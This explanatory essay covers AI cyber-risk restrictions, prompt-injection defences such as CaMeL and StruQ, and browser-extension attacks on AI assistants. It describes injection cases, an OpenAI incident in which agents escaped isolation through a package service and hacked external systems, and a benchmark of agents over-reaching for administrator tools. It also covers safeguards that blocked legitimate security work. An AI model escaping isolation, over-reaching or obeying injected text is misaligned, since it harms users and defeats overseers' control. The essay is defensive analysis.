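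A delay protects people only if software makers use it to fix flaws. Project Glasswing found more than 100,000 flaws between April and July, according to BriefTea's *Anthropic expands AI program for security teams to find software flaws*, which summarises a Reuters report. By May 22, maintainers had fixed only 97 of the 1,596 flaws disclosed to them, or 6%, according to figures repeated by the technology company WaveSpeed. That was only six weeks after the project began, and the pace may have improved since. In October Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the project had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

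Vetting also gives a company a record of who used its model and for what, which can help it spot abuse and close accounts. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the company keeps Mythos customers' data for 30 days by default to monitor safety. This may be a serious drawback for a security firm whose requests contain its clients' secrets. Anthropic exempts some vetted security customers from this retention and is preparing a system to monitor data stored on the customer's side. People who use an open model can avoid both the vetting and the record.

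Much of the burden of these restrictions falls on honest researchers and defenders. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, described running into Anthropic's new safeguards in April. Helton works in security, where people test a client's defences by attacking them, and wrote that AI agents greatly speed up this work. A safeguard may not be able to distinguish a legitimate test from a real attack, because the only difference may be whether the target agreed to it.

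Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's safeguards cautious at launch and expected them to affect some legitimate science and security work. Within days it faced a separate backlash for silently downgrading Fable 5 and apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In October, Anthropic said it was still working to reduce mistaken blocks on people writing secure software.

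Vetted customers can lose access too. Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time in 2026, and Anthropic restored it to some American organisations after the US government lifted export controls. An attacker with a downloaded model can't lose access this way. The NCSC's David Chismon argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Restrictions that mainly affect law-abiding customers could widen that gap. Vetted access is meant to narrow the gap, but it helps only people who know about it, qualify and get approved in time.

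### The missing figure for total abuse

Neither OpenAI's April announcement nor Anthropic's page for Mythos 5.2 estimates how many attacks the restrictions have prevented. Counts of blocked requests or closed accounts would not show this, because the customer may have gone elsewhere. The NCSC sees attacks from the victims' side, but a rise in attacks doesn't show how many more there would have been if Mythos Preview had been open to everyone in April.

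Researchers could at least measure how much an attacker loses by switching to a substitute. They could give people of similar skill the same simulated targets and let some use an unrestricted Mythos model, others the public version and others the best open model. Differences in success, time and cost would show how good the substitutes are, though not how many attackers would give up.

Anthropic has published part of this comparison. On a test of rediscovering known software flaws, Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% and Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 81.3%. The results table includes no open model, the substitute a blocked attacker is most likely to have.

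## Where the comparison between browser extensions and AI systems fails

When Google withdrew the blocking form of Web Request from most Chrome extensions, developers could work out fairly precisely what their extensions had lost. The loss is harder to determine when a company removes a tool from an AI agent, because the agent may take instructions from any text it reads, another tool may do the same job, and the agent decides for itself what to try next. Some AI companies do have one advantage over Google, because they run both the model and the software that carries out its requests.

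### Code, data and instructions

Manifest V3's ban on remotely hosted code works because Chrome can recognise a script by its form and address and refuse to run it. However, a sentence in an email may be information, an instruction or both, and an AI agent has to read it to find out which.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and elsewhere, makes this comparison in detail. Web pages load new code while they run, but the site's owner decides which scripts to include, and the browser can confine outside content to a restricted frame. An agent often can't tell where an instruction came from, and any limits it places on new instructions depend mostly on its training.

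Banning all new instructions would make agents much less useful. For example, an agent that reads a manual to learn how to use a service is following instructions it found in a document.

The strongest reply is that ordinary computers once had the same problem. They keep programs and data in the same memory, which let attackers disguise code as data. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, write that this weakness came to light in the 1970s and took roughly three decades to contain. One of the main remedies, from 2003, was a processor feature that blocks code from running in memory set aside for data. Code is easy to define today partly because engineers made it so, and they may manage something similar for language models. Even with the processor feature, though, attackers could reuse legitimate code already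 in memory, so abuse moved to a permitted channel.

### Separating instructions from data in 2026

Many developers put labels around untrusted text and tell the model not to follow any instructions within it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes this as useful but not a hard security boundary. A stronger method, StruQ, sends instructions and data through separate channels to a model trained to follow only the instruction channel. According to *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026), StruQ requires a retrained model and a different interface, so it may be impractical for developers who can use a model only through another company's API.

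Other researchers are changing how models work internally. *Heads of Security* (2026) reports that learned "attention gates", which affect how a model combines different parts of its input, make the model more resistant to prompt injection.

Pant and colleagues argue that no such method can be perfect as long as the model processes instructions and data in the same way. A model turns each piece of text into numbers. Suppose that someone has to guess from those numbers whether the text came from a trusted source, and that trusted and untrusted text are equally common. The lowest possible error rate is

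½ × (1 − TV)

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much the numbers for trusted text differ from those for untrusted text. It ranges from 0, when they follow the same pattern, to 1, when they never overlap. If TV is 0.98, even the best method for telling them apart is wrong 1% of the time.

The result is less discouraging than it sounds. Pant and colleagues prove that the numbers overlap at the model's input, where a word such as "the" looks the same whatever its source. They assume some overlap at later stages, where the model has combined each word with its context. Their theorem is also compatible with a model whose errors are extremely rare. It doesn't cover systems that enforce separation by design, such as those in which software outside the model decides which tool calls to allow.

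CaMeL, the defence that stopped every attack in one experiment described earlier, is such a system. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), one model writes a plan from the user's request without seeing any outside text. A second model reads the outside text but can't send instructions back to the first. Ordinary software then carries out the plan and labels each piece of data with its source and the people allowed to see it.

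Separating the two models fixes which actions the agent takes and in what order. But *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that outside text can still affect the details of those actions, such as the recipient of an email. CaMeL's labels are meant to prevent this, but when a model combines text from several sources, the software can only assume that the answer depends on all of them. After a few steps, nearly everything may count as untrusted, and the labels no longer help.

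*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes an agent with similar protections, tested on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Some kinds of task required weaker protections, and the comparison with CaMeL exposed gaps in CaMeL's defences. CaMeL also left most tasks unfinished in the earlier experiment. Developers can therefore separate instructions from data quite firmly when an agent can plan its work in advance, but have no equally good method for open-ended work.

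*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* predicts that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model alone. The earlier test of Claude Code's auto mode was more encouraging. But even perfect separation would not stop an agent from treating false information as true.

### Tools that can replace other tools

An extension that uses Declarative Net Request can apply only the kinds of rule that Chrome offers. Some of an agent's tools have no such limits. A code runner can do almost anything a program can do, and a browser tool can use any website.

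A hypothetical agent has ten tools, including one that sends mail, one that edits a calendar and one that shares files. Another is a browser in which the user is signed in to all three services. If the company removes the three specialised tools, the agent has 30% fewer tools but can still do everything it could before through the browser. The number of tools removed is therefore a poor measure of how much safer an agent has become.

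Rules for broad tools are also hard to write. A rule for a payment tool can limit the amount or the recipient, but a browser tool's basic action is a click, which might open a menu or confirm a bank transfer. Distinguishing the two requires software that can interpret the page.

It is also easy to overlook one of the many things a broad tool can do. Claude Code used to ask for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but it allowed one common command without asking. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how hidden instructions in a file could cause Claude Code to leak a developer's secrets through that command.

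Extensions can have broad access too, since a user may let one read and change every website. A company can also limit what a broad tool can reach without listing everything the tool can do. A code runner with no network connection can't replace a missing mail tool, no matter what program the agent writes. The services and data an agent can reach are a much better measure of its power than the number of its tools.

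This works only if the company finds every connection. In an OpenAI incident discussed in the same paper, agents in internal training and evaluation runs had no direct internet connection, but they reached the internet through a shared service that supplied software packages. They also used the service to communicate between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' safeguards for these runs. The paper treats the incident as a failure to check every path rather than proof that isolation can't work. That seems fair, but the incident also shows how hard it is to check every path.

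### Agents that choose more powerful tools than they need

OpenAI's agents acted without direction from an outside attacker. An extension that loses an interface stops working properly until its developer rewrites it, but an agent that loses a tool can try another one seconds later. Anthropic has also seen its models get around restrictions that nobody had thought to write down.

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether agents choose more powerful tools than a task requires. They created 544 simulated tasks in eight fields, including coding, healthcare and government. Each task came with six tools, three with limited powers and three with greater ones. For example, an agent enrolling a student on a course could use the normal enrolment system or an administrator's tool that bypassed the rules. Two AI models and then human reviewers checked that any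 one of the six tools was enough to finish the task.

The first time the agent used each limited tool, it got a temporary error, such as a message that the service was briefly unavailable. The limited tools worked when the agent tried again, while the powerful tools worked immediately. The agent had up to five turns, and the researchers counted it as over-reaching if it used a powerful tool before trying all three limited ones.

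Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of tasks. The table shows overall rates for six models, along with separate rates for three of the five kinds of risk. Yang and colleagues state the first two overall rates, and the other four can be calculated from their breakdown by kind of risk.

| Model | All tasks | Tools with administrator powers | Tools that skip safety checks | Tools that affect more users or systems |
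|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 83.5% | 87.1% | 37.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 72.7% | 74.1% | 28.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.1% | 49.6% | 49.1% | 17.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5% | 27.3% | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 14.4% | 5.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 2.6% | 3.6% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

Two small models that people can run on their own computers over-reached most often. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B still over-reached in about a third of tasks, so size doesn't fully explain the differences.

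Errors caused most of the over-reaching by GPT-5.2. It chose a powerful tool first in only five of the 544 tasks, but turned to one 13 times after one limited tool failed and 35 times after two failed. This is a milder fault than choosing administrator powers from the start, and a busy employee might do the same after two failures. The tool descriptions were deliberately neutral, so the models saw no warning that a tool was dangerous or meant for emergencies. Real agents may see such warnings, but they may also meet far more errors in a long task than this test allowed.

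Training models to refuse harmful requests did not stop them from over-reaching for powerful tools. In one model, it cut the score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but over-reaching rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Telling agents to prefer limited tools helped, though less so after errors. Training them to retry and to use powerful tools last worked better. It reduced Qwen3-8B's over-reaching rate from 64.9% to 27.0%, with almost no loss on general tests. The training tasks closely resembled the test tasks, so the improvement may be smaller in real work.

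Yang and colleagues' results suggest a risk in removing tools, although they did not remove any themselves. An agent may respond to a missing tool much as it does to one that keeps failing. If a company removes a narrow tool and leaves a broad one that does the same job, the agent may use the broad one more often. The removal could then increase the damage from a mistake or a hijacking, even if attackers behave as before.

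However, an agent can choose only among the tools it has access to. If the company removes the powerful tools and keeps the limited ones, the agent cannot over-reach in this way, whichever tools it would otherwise choose. Developers can also train a model to be more careful, while Google has no such influence over the people who write malicious extensions.

### Who can see the calls and change the rules

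A company that runs both the model and the gateway for its tool calls can record every call and change the rules for all its users in a day. Google's switch to Manifest V3, by contrast, took years, largely because independent developers had to rewrite their extensions.

Central control also allows checks that an extension store can't make. In Claude Code and Cowork, tool calls pass through software that can inspect each result before the model reads it. Anthropic says a small, fast model can do the inspection. A store reviewer sees an extension's package but not the web pages and messages that the extension will later handle.

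But companies have less control over agents that run on people's own computers. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported several flaws in Claude Code, three of which let code from a project folder run before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed those three by making Claude Code wait for the user's agreement before it reads the project's settings. A check on Anthropic's servers would not have helped, because the code ran on the user's machine before the model did anything.

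Connectors also weaken central control. Anthropic first ran local connectors inside Cowork's virtual machine, but they were hard to audit there, updates to the virtual machine could break them, and some needed access to other programs on the computer. Anthropic therefore moved them outside. It now treats them like any other software a user installs and lets administrators decide which ones to allow. With a remote connector, the AI company can record what its model requested but not what the company running the connector did with the data.

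Someone who runs an open model with their own tools avoids the gateway, so central control is weakest over the people who most want to avoid supervision and strongest over customers who stay with one company's hosted product. Google also has some control over extensions, since it can remove them from its store and has disabled old ones in users' browsers.

### Approvals that go out of date

In some respects extensions are still a good guide to AI systems. Remote connectors, like extensions, can change after someone has approved them.

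A remote connector may even be riskier than an extension. New extension code has to go through the store, but a connector's operator can change the program on its server without sending anyone a new version. This resembles the remotely hosted code that Google banned. Anthropic suggests first testing connectors from outside its directory with fake data. This can reveal existing malicious behavior, but not changes the operator makes later.

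### AI assistants that an ordinary extension could hijack

Old interfaces can also become more dangerous when a platform adds AI. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that an extension with basic permissions could take over Chrome's panel for Gemini, Google's AI assistant. Once the user opened the panel, and without any further action from them, the extension could turn on the camera and microphone without permission, read files on the computer and take screenshots of websites.

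The extension had access to Declarative Net Request, which Chrome deliberately lets extensions use to affect ordinary websites. The flaw was that extensions could also use it to affect the Gemini panel, which was a confused deputy in Hardy's terms because it has powers no extension should have.

Unit 42 reported the flaw (CVE-2026-0628) to Google on October 23, 2025. Google fixed it in early January 2026, before Unit 42 published its findings. Google did not have to withdraw Declarative Net Request, a step that would have hurt ad blockers.

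In September 2026, the security company Forever Security described a wider set of attacks called BragJack, which included the Chrome flaw and similar ones in four other products. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) lists the results:

| Product | What a malicious extension could do | Severity score, out of 10 | Reward paid to researchers |
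|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome | Read files, use the camera and microphone | 8.8 | $7,000 |
| Perplexity Comet | Control the agent, read files and browsing history | None published | $7,000 |
| Microsoft Edge | Control the agent | 4.2 | $5,000 |
| Opera Neon | Control the agent | None published | $900 |
| Claude in Chrome | Control the agent | None published | $600 |

Microsoft fixed the flaw in Edge on July 2. The findings for Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome come from Forever Security's own account and have no entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. All five attacks were demonstrations, and The Hacker News reported no sign that criminals had used them. An attacker would first have to get an extension into the victim's browser, which is realistic given the many malicious extensions in the Chrome and Edge stores.

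LayerX, another security company, reported that even an extension with no special permissions could hijack Claude in Chrome. Anthropic told LayerX that it already knew about the problem and would fix it in the next version. LayerX called the fix partial and said the attack still worked.

A user who installed an ad blocker before Chrome had an AI panel could not have known that the same permission might one day give the extension access to the camera. The platform's owner therefore has to review an interface when introducing it and again whenever a new feature expands what the interface can access.

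An attacker may not need an extension. At the 2026 Black Hat security conference, researchers from Zenity Labs showed that an email, a calendar invitation or a link could make five AI browsers act against their users, according to Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet*. These included four of the five products on Forever Security's list. *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reported on a separate test in which four of seven AI browsers could be tricked into handing over personal data. Tighter rules for extensions would not stop attacks that arrive as text.

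The same-origin policy, another old browser rule, might help with both kinds of attack. It stops one website from reading another's data, so a recipe site can't see an open bank account. An AI assistant can often read both. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends extending the policy to AI agents. A strict version would limit the damage from a hijacked agent, but it would also block ordinary requests such as copying a flight from an email into a calendar. Browser makers would have to let users approve exceptions, which attackers could then try to abuse.
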